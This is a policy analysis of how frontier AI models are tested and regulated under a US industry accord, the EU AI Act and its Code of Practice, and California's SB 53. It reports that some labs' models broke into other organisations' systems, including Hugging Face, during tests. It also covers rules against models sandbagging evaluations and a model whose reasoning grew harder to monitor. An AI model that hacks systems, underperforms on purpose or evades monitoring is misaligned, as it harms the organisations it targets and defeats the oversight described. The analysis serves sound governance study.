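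The companies promise four layers of controls and audits, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes and paraphrases the text at length. Each company will have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These controls must address cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. They cover more subjects and a longer period than the order does. The clause on hacking came after several signatories' models broke into other organisations' systems over the summer.

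An internal team will then check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems. The usefulness of these checks depends on whether managers listen to the team. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

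The external layer is an independent auditor or evaluator, who will assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". That wording limits the audit considerably. If a company intends its filter to stop 90% of requests for help with cyberattacks, the auditor only has to confirm that it does, not consider whether letting through the other 10% is acceptable. The company also picks the auditor, and the promise sets no minimum level of access for the audit.

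Finally, an independent board committee will receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensure that the company addresses their findings. This changes little for OpenAI, which already had such a committee, and the promise of outside evaluation changes little for Anthropic, which had already promised it. The accord changes more for a company like Meta, which had no recorded outside testing in late 2025.

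Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the phrase gives courts and regulators nothing to apply. Duball notes that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism, and Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. However, a named signatory at each company has publicly promised, alongside the president, that the company will have an outside audit. A company that skipped the audit would have to explain itself to its customers, its staff and perhaps the White House. In this respect the accord resembles the Helsinki Final Act, but it is far less precise.

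Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the agreement and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". An overseer could at least announce that a company had broken the agreement, though it includes no agreed test for deciding whether one has.

Opinions on the accord differed mainly over self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path towards an industry standard but noted that other questions remained unanswered. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers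 would reduce the risks.

The signatories accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and Zuckerberg described the accord as a start. For now, the six companies have agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, so they will decide among themselves what the accord requires.

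## What does the EU code of practice count as enough testing?

The European Union has written far more about testing than the White House has. Its AI Act requires providers, the companies that put models on the EU market, to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models and manage the risks. The Act calls these "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" but does not describe the tests. Those details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), written by independent experts whom the European Commission appointed. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not prove that a provider has complied with the Act.

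According to *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), legislators kept the Act broad so that it would not go out of date. European standards bodies would normally have supplied the detail, but they can take years, so appointed experts drafted the code instead. The experts finished in eleven months, with contributions from more than 1,000 participants.

The chairs wrote the chapter on the assumption that it would cover only 5 to 15 providers, as they explain in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Act presumes that a model belongs to the covered class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the chairs warned that hundreds of models could exceed that threshold within a few years.

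### A model's path through the Code

Suppose a company that has signed the Code plans to release a new flagship model on 30 June. It needs a safety framework with final internal approval by 16 June, two weeks before the release. During training, it runs lighter tests, such as automated question sets, at trigger points it chooses. It must carry out a full assessment before the release.

The assessment begins with identifying risks. Every signatory must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Of these, the American federal review covers only cyberattacks. Signatories must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm.

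Next, the company analyses each risk. It evaluates the model, gathers other evidence such as incident records and expert interviews, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a range of percentages or a word such as "moderate".

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the model with risk tiers. It defines the tiers itself, but they must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company must also leave a safety margin for tests that understate the model's capabilities, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" but does not specify its size. If an unacceptable tier starts at a score of 50%, a model that scores 45% would be acceptable with a three-point margin but not with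 a ten-point one.

If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must not proceed with development, internal use or release. It has to add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and assess the risks again. But the full assessment is due only before the model goes on the market, so until then the company can rely on the lighter tests unless their results or an incident require more.

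Finally, the company must submit a Model Report by 30 June to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include all relevant test results, explain how the company scored each test and brought out the model's abilities, and give at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 working days late, around 21 July, as long as it submits an interim version with the justification on time.

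Under the Code, the company decides whether its model's risks are acceptable. The AI Office does not approve the model, and it might not see the full evidence until three weeks after public release.

### The standard for the tests

Evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art". The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology "that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as whatever providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. A provider therefore can't defend a test merely by showing that its rivals use the same one, as it could under the Frontier Model Forum's reports. The forefront is hard to identify because the Code doesn't list state-of-the-art tests or name anyone to keep such a list. But it requires signatories to read the chapter in line with any guidance from the AI Office.

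Tests must also meet three scientific conditions. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test setting. Testers can show this by using large enough samples, repeating the test under different conditions and keeping the test questions out of the training data. External validity means the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means other researchers can get consistent results using the same data, code and conditions.

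These are ordinary scientific standards, and the Code leaves the numbers to the provider. For example, it doesn't define "large enough." A model that succeeds in 26% of its attempts at a simulated cyberattack still has about a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row. At 95% confidence, ten straight failures therefore can't rule out a success rate of 25%, but 100 straight failures would rule out any rate above about 3%. How many attempts a provider needs depends on how low a success rate it has to prove, and the provider sets that when it defines its tiers.

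The rule on elicitation is more concrete. Testers must try at least as hard to bring out the model's abilities as people who might misuse it would, and must give it the tools it is likely to have in real use. They must also reduce the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately underperforming. Careful prompting and public tools might be enough to test a scenario involving a lone beginner, but if a well-funded group has stolen the model, testers may need to retrain it as that group would.

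But the provider writes the scenarios, so it also has a lot of influence over how capable the attacker is. The code is more specific about protecting models from theft, where it sets a benchmark that the elicitation rule lacks. Providers must guard against outside attackers, including a team comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months with up to €1 million.

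The Code partly settles how to count refusals. Test teams must have the engineering support to find and fix refusals that "might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". A provider would therefore struggle to defend counting refusals as failures, but it could still leave them out, count them as successes or rerun the tasks on a version that doesn't refuse. In the earlier example of 100 dangerous tasks, that choice would still decide whether the model reached the provider's tier if the tier started just above 50%.

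Providers must test their safeguards too, including against people who try to trick the model or retrain it to remove its refusals. The more a provider's case for release depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test it. A company that argues its model can't help with a harmful task needs less of this testing than one that argues its model could help but a filter stops it. The Code doesn't specify how many hours of red teaming are required or what rate of successful attacks is acceptable.

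The code requires a test team to have both technical skill and knowledge of the danger it is testing for. Suitable evidence of this expertise includes a relevant PhD, a published and widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. The team must have adequate staff, computing power and information, such as relevant training data and past results. Where appropriate, it also gets access to the model's internal workings and to a version with the fewest safeguards.

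The Code gives 20 working days as an example of a period that suits most risks and methods, not as a strict minimum. A provider could allow ten days if it could show that this was long enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests.

Testing continues after release. A provider must update its Model Report if something materially undermines the report's original justification, such as a serious incident, a better test method or a new ability. Giving the older model web search also counts, because the Code lists access to additional tools as an example. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new assessment before offering the changed model. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one is less than a month away, or the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an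 earlier one.

### When a provider can do without outside evaluators

Signatories must have independent external evaluators test the model in addition to their own staff. The Code allows two exceptions.

A provider can go ahead without outside testers if it searched early and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. The Code's example of a suitable search is a public call open for 20 working days. The provider must then count the lack of outside testing as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain itself in the Model Report. The provider decides how much weight to give this uncertainty.

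The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from a negligible margin of error, though the provider may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The provider must also know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. If the model meets these conditions for every risk, the provider is exempt from the six-monthly updates as well as outside testing, and need not publish a summary of its report.

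This saves work on models that add nothing dangerous, such as a cheaper version of an existing product. It is also stricter than the Frontier Model Forum's "about as well", because it starts from no increase at all. The weak point is the choice of reference model. A model released since the Code appeared can serve as the reference only if it has gone through the full assessment. A model that was already on the market can qualify without ever having been tested to the Code's standard, if the provider knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. It is unclear whether a model excused from outside testing can become the reference for the next one. If it can, minor gains could add up over several releases.

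After release, unless the similarity exception applies, the provider must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version, a version with the fewest safeguards and any available record of the model's reasoning. The provider normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days, and it must not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, such as not misusing users' data.

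### Scoring the evaluators

Under the Code, an independent evaluator does not depend on the provider financially, operationally or in its management, and reaches its conclusions free from the provider's control. A qualified evaluator has expertise in the relevant danger, experience of evaluating models and good information security. An evaluator that earns 5% of its income from a provider is probably independent and one that earns 80% probably isn't, but the Code sets no threshold.

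The AI Office plans to score evaluators on qualification and independence, and it presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which introduces the workshop report of 21 October, the experts reacted positively but raised some concerns. They also suggested clarifications and criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The report gives the AI Office's current views, which may change as the field develops.

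The scores would cover evaluators that providers hire. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop excluded the experts whom the Commission may appoint for its own tests of a model. A provider would therefore still choose its own evaluator. Scoring could stop it from hiring a firm that is incompetent or depends on its money, but the provider could still pick the most lenient firm that qualifies. It must explain its choice in the Model Report based on the evaluator's qualifications, which wouldn't reveal leniency.

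The AI Office is now considering evaluators who work inside a company, as METR's team does at Anthropic. In November the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited proposals for a workshop in January 2027. Its questions include who could grade such evaluators, what access they should have, and on what grounds a provider might redact or delay their reports. The last question matters in practice because Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November assessment.

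### What is fixed and what is left open

| Matter | What the Code fixes | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Four that every signatory must assess | Which others matter, and the scenarios for all of them |
| Elicitation | At least the effort that relevant attackers could make | How capable those attackers are |
| Threshold | Measurable tiers and a safety margin | Where the tiers start and how wide the margin is |
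| Time | 20 working days, as an example | The actual period |
| Outside testing | Required, with two exceptions | Which qualified evaluator to use |
| Release | A full assessment first and a report to the AI Office | Whether the risk is acceptable |
| Repeat testing | A new report every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Whether a change justifies an earlier one |

Most of the Code's figures concern deadlines, samples and staff, and none is a score that a model must stay below. The Code therefore specifies the process much more precisely than the result, so two providers could both follow it closely and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

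This approach was deliberate. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out key performance indicators, the measurable targets some readers had expected, and strengthened reporting duties instead. Providers would have more freedom in how they tested but would have to explain more of what they did.

The European Commission can narrow that freedom later without rewriting the Code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) does this for the rules on who manages risk inside a company. It interprets those rules by their wording, context and purpose, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the result into a detailed checklist. A similar report on what makes a sample "large enough" or a margin "appropriate" would affect test results more directly.

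### Who decides what counts as a good reason?

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Maria Federica Martino Lena (2026) argues that providers still largely set the standard for explaining their own decisions. The Code requires them to justify certain decisions, such as their criteria for acceptable risk, but leaves them discretion over how much to justify and what counts as adequate. Many other decisions are not recorded as decisions because they look like technical steps.

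Her first example is OpenAI's choice to count Astra's refusals as successes. She considers the choice defensible, but points out that it reflects a preference for one kind of error over another, and that the system card doesn't distinguish it from a technical step. Her second example comes from the same document, where OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying mainly on its underlying alignment. Better science might allow a more accurate measurement of how much monitorability was lost, but it couldn't determine how much loss is tolerable. Her third example is Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from British testers, days before it promised to admit outside evaluators.

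Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where providers must make such judgements. It could follow the Code's stages, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Providers would have to place each decision in the taxonomy and give the principles behind it, but they could still decide as they liked. If four companies counted refusals as successes and a fifth counted them as failures, for example, the AI Office could see the difference and ask the fifth company to explain it.

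The Code already requires some of this. Providers must tell the AI Office how they scored each test and how they elicited the model's capabilities. They must also keep records of key decisions and their reasons for choosing particular methods, and the AI Office can request these records. But the AI Office has to know what to ask for, and the public gets at most a summary. The taxonomy would give every provider the same list of questions and make the answers easier to compare. It wouldn't rule out bad answers, though, and companies could learn to fill it with stock phrases.

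GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, reports that biological risk evaluations are also hard to compare across providers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. For example, OpenAI gave test scores for Astra, while Anthropic estimated how much time Mythos 5.2 saved, so a regulator can't tell from these results which model would help an attacker more.

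GovAI identifies two further obstacles to oversight. Providers have mostly tested the versions of their models that the general public gets, and have less consistently tested versions for approved users, such as one with fewer restrictions for biologists. Regulators also see little of how providers monitor and respond to worrying findings, before or after release.

The report makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five areas. Providers should evaluate the versions they offer to trusted users, and set up procedures for monitoring, escalating and reporting biological risks after release. They should tie each capability threshold to a named response, and use a standard format to report how much help a model gives. They should also report how well their safeguards work and withstand misuse. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*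 had found in June that there was no agreed way to judge how effective such safeguards are.

GovAI works with the regulator it is advising. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the AI Office had hired a consortium including GovAI and SecureBio to monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI, with SecureBio developing biological tests. GovAI may therefore have an interest in more testing, but the incompatible evidence on Astra and Mythos 5.2 independently supports its main finding.

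### Do ageing tests justify the discretion?

The argument for leaving the choice of tests open is that a fixed test can soon stop measuring anything useful. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its biology tests for this reason. If the Code had named those tests in 2025, providers might still have to run them in 2027 and could point to the results as proof of compliance. Soder and Prović write that very specific rules can be obsolete before they take effect, while vague ones leave companies unsure what compliance means.

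The "state of the art" requirement avoids some of this because it rises as methods improve, without anyone amending the text. The Code also recognises that a provider may find a more efficient way to achieve equal or better safety. A fixed list of tests would discourage such innovation and let developers train their models to pass those particular tests.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants the Code to prescribe particular tests or pass marks, but a weaker one to Martino Lena and GovAI, who are mainly asking for other things. Martino Lena accepts that fixed standards may be the wrong goal when the technology moves so fast, and her taxonomy would record choices without dictating them. Most of GovAI's priorities concern which situations to test and how to report the results.

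Reporting rules also stay useful for longer than tests. A rule that providers publish three versions of every score, with refusals counted as failures, counted as successes and left out, would work equally well for a virology quiz in 2025 and a simulated laboratory in 2028. So would a rule that they state the number of attempts, the safety margin and the resources they assumed an attacker would have. Providers could change their tests as often as necessary, and the AI Office could still see whether one company's margin was a third of everyone else's.

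With a common format, companies may concentrate on whatever the form covers, and a new kind of danger may not fit it. Regular revision would limit that problem. The Code's chairs recommended regular reviews, such as every two years, with guidance from the AI Office in between and emergency updates in rare cases. On a two-year cycle, the first review would fall in July 2027. Martino Lena wants her taxonomy included in the next revision, and GovAI notes that some of its recommendations depend on new guidance or a revised Code.

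## How binding is the EU reading, and who has the last word?

A company that refuses to sign the Code of Practice still has to test its models. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The provider must also carry out and document adversarial testing, or red teaming, and it must assess and mitigate systemic risks. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

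Article 55 is fully binding but vaguely worded, like the Sherman Act. It doesn't specify how long a provider must test or what result is good enough. American courts have had more than a century to settle what the Sherman Act means, but the Commission has been able to enforce Article 55 only since August 2026.

### What signing changes

A provider that follows the Code may use it "to demonstrate compliance" with Article 55. If the AI Office asks how the provider evaluates its models, the provider can answer with the safety framework and Model Reports that the Code already requires. The Commission has said it will then focus on whether the provider keeps its commitments. *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, adds that the AI Office will take those commitments into account when it sets a fine, although a provider that follows the Code can still be fined.

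A provider that hasn't signed the Code has the same legal duties but must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". If a signatory tested a new model for ten working days using only its own staff, it could cite the Code's rules on when a shorter period or the absence of outside testers is acceptable. A non-signatory that did the same would have to make its own case that its testing matched the state of the art. Latham & Watkins expect the AI Office to look for measures comparable to the Code's, but note that holding a non-signatory to the Code would undermine the Code's voluntary nature.

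A company that signs the Code has only evidence of compliance, which the Commission can examine and reject. Signing is often said to create a legal presumption of compliance, but Article 55 of the Act reserves the "presumption of conformity" for companies that comply with a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request. Under that presumption, the regulator assumes that the company has complied unless it can show otherwise.

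Even a provider that followed a harmonised standard would be presumed to comply only with the duties the standard covered, so a standard for cybersecurity tests would create no presumption about biological ones. No harmonised standard exists yet for these models. Under Article 55, providers may rely on the Code only until one is published, so a standard could eventually replace the Code.

The Commission could also strengthen the Code itself by giving it "general validity" across the EU. Under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, this is a separate step from approval. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the Code on 1 August 2025 after assessing whether it adequately covers the legal duties. To give it general validity, the Commission may adopt an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation on which a committee of member states votes. Latham & Watkins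 describe the 2025 approval as having given the Code general validity, but that conflates the two steps. The Commission treats them as separate in its guidance on a different code, about labelling AI-generated content.

The Act doesn't specify what general validity would change. On one reading, the Code would become the only accepted way to show compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign it. The voluntary Code would then be compulsory in practice, and those companies would have good reason to challenge it in court.

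### Who signed

Twenty-six companies signed the Code in summer 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Aleph Alpha of Germany and Mistral of France. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

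The number of signatures is a poor measure of the safety chapter's uptake, because many of the smaller signatories have no model with systemic risk. More usefully, the European Commission stated in its guidance on the start of enforcement in August 2026 that most providers of the most advanced models had signed the Code and were implementing it.

### The powers since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not punish a provider that broke these rules. On 2 August 2026 it gained four main powers.

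| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It can fine a provider that doesn't answer or gives misleading answers |
| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or through independent experts | The AI Office must consult the Board first |
| 93 | Demand corrective measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measures must be necessary and appropriate |
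| 101 | Fine the provider | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, 3% would be only €3 million, so the €15 million limit applies instead.

A provider that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply with the rules. A model released in September 2025 had to comply from the start, although the Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2026.

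Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model on only two grounds. It can evaluate a model to check whether the provider complied, if the answers to a request for information were not enough to judge. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, especially after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission.

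Once the AI Office has grounds, it can ask for far more than a public user sees. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that it can request source code, and that a provider must comply or face a fine. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reported that the draft rules for these evaluations also listed a model's weights and access to its hosting infrastructure. With the weights, evaluators could make a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, so they would no longer have to accept the provider's choice of how to count refusals.

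The Commission's strongest measure is to remove a model from the market. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that "in extreme cases" it could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

### From the first letters to a possible investigation

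The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, warns in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than the title suggests. He inferred from the questions that the AI Office expected companies to have used the first year to prepare their documents and choose a way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55.

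On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than thirty providers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), on the Spanish site TIC's en la Web. Some of the requests concerned safety, and others copyright and transparency.

The next requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the requests on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that article, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had already received documents volunteered by the companies but found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their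 models.

By late November the Commission's questions had become more specific. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a report that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. Besides the break-ins, the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, as OpenAI had found with Astra.

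On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed the report and a spokesperson's reply that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the answers. The Commission had therefore not publicly ruled that any provider had tested too little. Companies can see from a request what the AI Office wants to know, and may adjust their practices to be ready for the next one, but they cannot learn from it which answers would be good enough.

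### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

Any case about the summer's break-ins would first have to settle whether the Act covers them. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that a break-in during a test is a research accident outside the AI Office's powers. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts questioned how far those powers extend, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were contesting the Act's reach.

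The Commission has a textual argument too. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. If the exclusion covered everything a company did before release, the word "development" would have little effect. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

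The companies' argument is considerably weaker for a model that customers in the EU could already use than for one that never went on sale. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face incident was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on the EU market at the time, OpenAI would find it hard to rely on an exclusion that ends when a model goes on sale.

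The answer also affects ordinary testing. Under the Code, signatories promise not to proceed with development or internal use if the risks are unacceptable. If the companies' reading prevailed, they might have no legal duty to keep that promise until the model was released, and the AI Office might have to wait until then to examine the tests.

### Whose reading prevails

The Court of Justice of the European Union has the last word on what the Act means. It can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine that the Commission imposes under Article 101. But it can rule only when somebody brings a case, and a company that chose to sign the Code has little reason to challenge it. The first case is most likely to come from a provider contesting a fine or an order to withdraw a model. A judgment could take years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete.

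The Commission ranks next, and for most companies its view will matter more than the Court's. Its decisions bind the provider concerned unless the Court annuls them. The AI Office has no separate authority, because the Act treats every reference to it as a reference to the Commission. Politicians therefore lead the institution that decides whether a provider has tested enough. Uuk's newsletter summarises a Financial Times report that the EU is renewing its push for a global AI agreement now that the midterms have weakened Trump. Hopes for that agreement could affect when the Commission acts against American companies.

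The Board and the scientific panel can influence these decisions but not make them. The AI Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model, but Article 92 doesn't require the Board's consent. A formal alert from the panel can give the AI Office grounds for an evaluation.

Guidelines carry less weight. They set out how the Commission reads the Act, and the Court is free to disagree. A careful provider will follow them anyway, because the Commission would struggle to justify fining a company for doing what its own guidance recommended. Signatories have also agreed to read the Code's safety chapter in line with the guidelines.

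Studies published by the Commission have the least authority. The October report addresses how providers should interpret Commitment 8, the part of the Code about who manages risk inside a company. It separates four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the system works. It also draws on two principles of EU law: proportionality, which means that a burden should not exceed what its aim requires, and *effet utile*, which means that an interpretation should give a rule practical effect.

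The report binds nobody, but its method could also settle arguments about testing. For example, the Code requires an "appropriate" safety margin. That word alone would allow almost any margin a provider could defend, but the Code also lists several things the margin must allow for, so a three-point margin that covered only errors in testing would be too small. *Effet utile* would count against a margin so thin that it never changed a decision, while proportionality would limit how much extra caution the AI Office could demand. A provider that had ignored such an analysis would have to explain why if the Commission later adopted it.

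The provider reads the Code before any of these interpreters do, and its reading stands until someone with more authority finds out about it and objects.

### Can 36 people check what a developer tells them?

Stan reported in July that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people. METR has six people inside Anthropic alone. If the EU unit assigned six people to each company, it could cover six companies and would have nobody left to read Model Reports or follow up on the requests to the other providers.

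The AI Office also depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese financial news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). In November, three civil society groups made a broader criticism in an open letter to EU leaders, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims such as how much computing power a company used and how its models scored.

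A regulator doesn't have to check everything if the penalty for lying is large enough and the chance of detection is high enough. Tax authorities audit only a few returns, and most people still fill in the rest with some care. But suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion hides a bad test result, and the AI Office has a 5% chance of finding out. Even at the maximum fine of €600 million, the expected penalty is €30 million, little more than half a day's turnover. Delaying a launch by a month could easily cost more. The threat of withdrawal from the market strengthens the deterrent, but only if the company believes the Commission would use it.

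Whistleblowers could improve the odds of detection without many more staff. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has launched a tool for them, along with a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other providers' models. An employee who knows that a team dropped an alarming result can tell the AI Office what no Model Report would reveal. But these channels depend on people coming forward, and they are unlikely to uncover a danger that the company has missed.

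The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation, and it already gets help from the consortium that includes GovAI and SecureBio. Article 92 allows the Commission to use independent experts, including members of the scientific panel. An adviser can improve how the AI Office designs its tests, and outside experts can add to its staff for a particular investigation. With their help, 36 people could probably examine one or two suspect models in depth, but they could not repeat the tests for every major release. The experts also come from the same small pool that developers hire from.

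Evaluators embedded in AI companies would allow more continuous checking. For its January workshop on embedded evaluators, the European Commission is asking whether their access should be continuous or periodic, whether they should see training data and models that only staff can use, and who should settle disputes if evaluators want to widen an investigation. The AI Office also raises the possibility of rotating individual evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods, which would make it harder for them to become too close to the company or move straight into a job there.

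Embedded evaluators could notice a discarded test or an undisclosed model that a regulator reading documents would miss. But the workshop is only a consultation, and the AI Office hasn't said whether they would report to it. If they reported only to the company and the public, the AI Office might see only the evidence the company left unredacted, like readers of METR's November assessment, which Anthropic redacted in part.

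## What do US state laws require, and who interprets them?

No federal law requires a developer to test a frontier model before release, but several states hold developers to the testing they promise. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first of these laws and took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that also requires audits.

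### Whom SB 53 covers

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The total includes later training, so a model trained with 7 × 10^25 calculations in the original run and 4 × 10^25 in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning exceeds the threshold.

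Anyone who trains such a model must publish basic information when releasing it and report serious safety incidents. The testing duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with an extremely capable model and revenue of $400 million would not need a safety framework.

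Because computing power is only a rough guide to danger, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. The department cannot change them itself.

The law covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A model that coaches a human hacker through an attack may fall outside this definition, because a human is directing the attack.

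### What a framework must describe

A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten matters, several of which concern testing. The developer must explain how it defines its capability thresholds, how it assesses whether a model has reached them, and how it chooses safeguards based on the results. It must also describe how it reviews those results before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company, and how it uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.

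These duties require developers to describe their approach, but the law lets them choose it. In its Frontier Governance Framework, which it names as its framework under SB 53, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek input from external experts. A developer that rarely used outside testers could satisfy this part of the law by accurately saying so.

The framework must also cover how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The Frontier Model Forum's reports could therefore matter legally. If a developer promised to follow industry practice on elicitation, a court might have to decide what that practice was, and the Forum's reports would be obvious evidence.

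When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. It must also send summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't obtain those summaries through a records request. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

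### How a promise becomes a legal duty

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to 500 attempts at each simulated cyberattack before a release, then releases a model after 200. California's SB 53 sets no minimum number of attempts, but the developer has violated the law by failing to follow its own framework. The state's Attorney General can ask a court for a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on the violation's severity. If the developer also announced that it had followed its framework, that could be another violation, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance.

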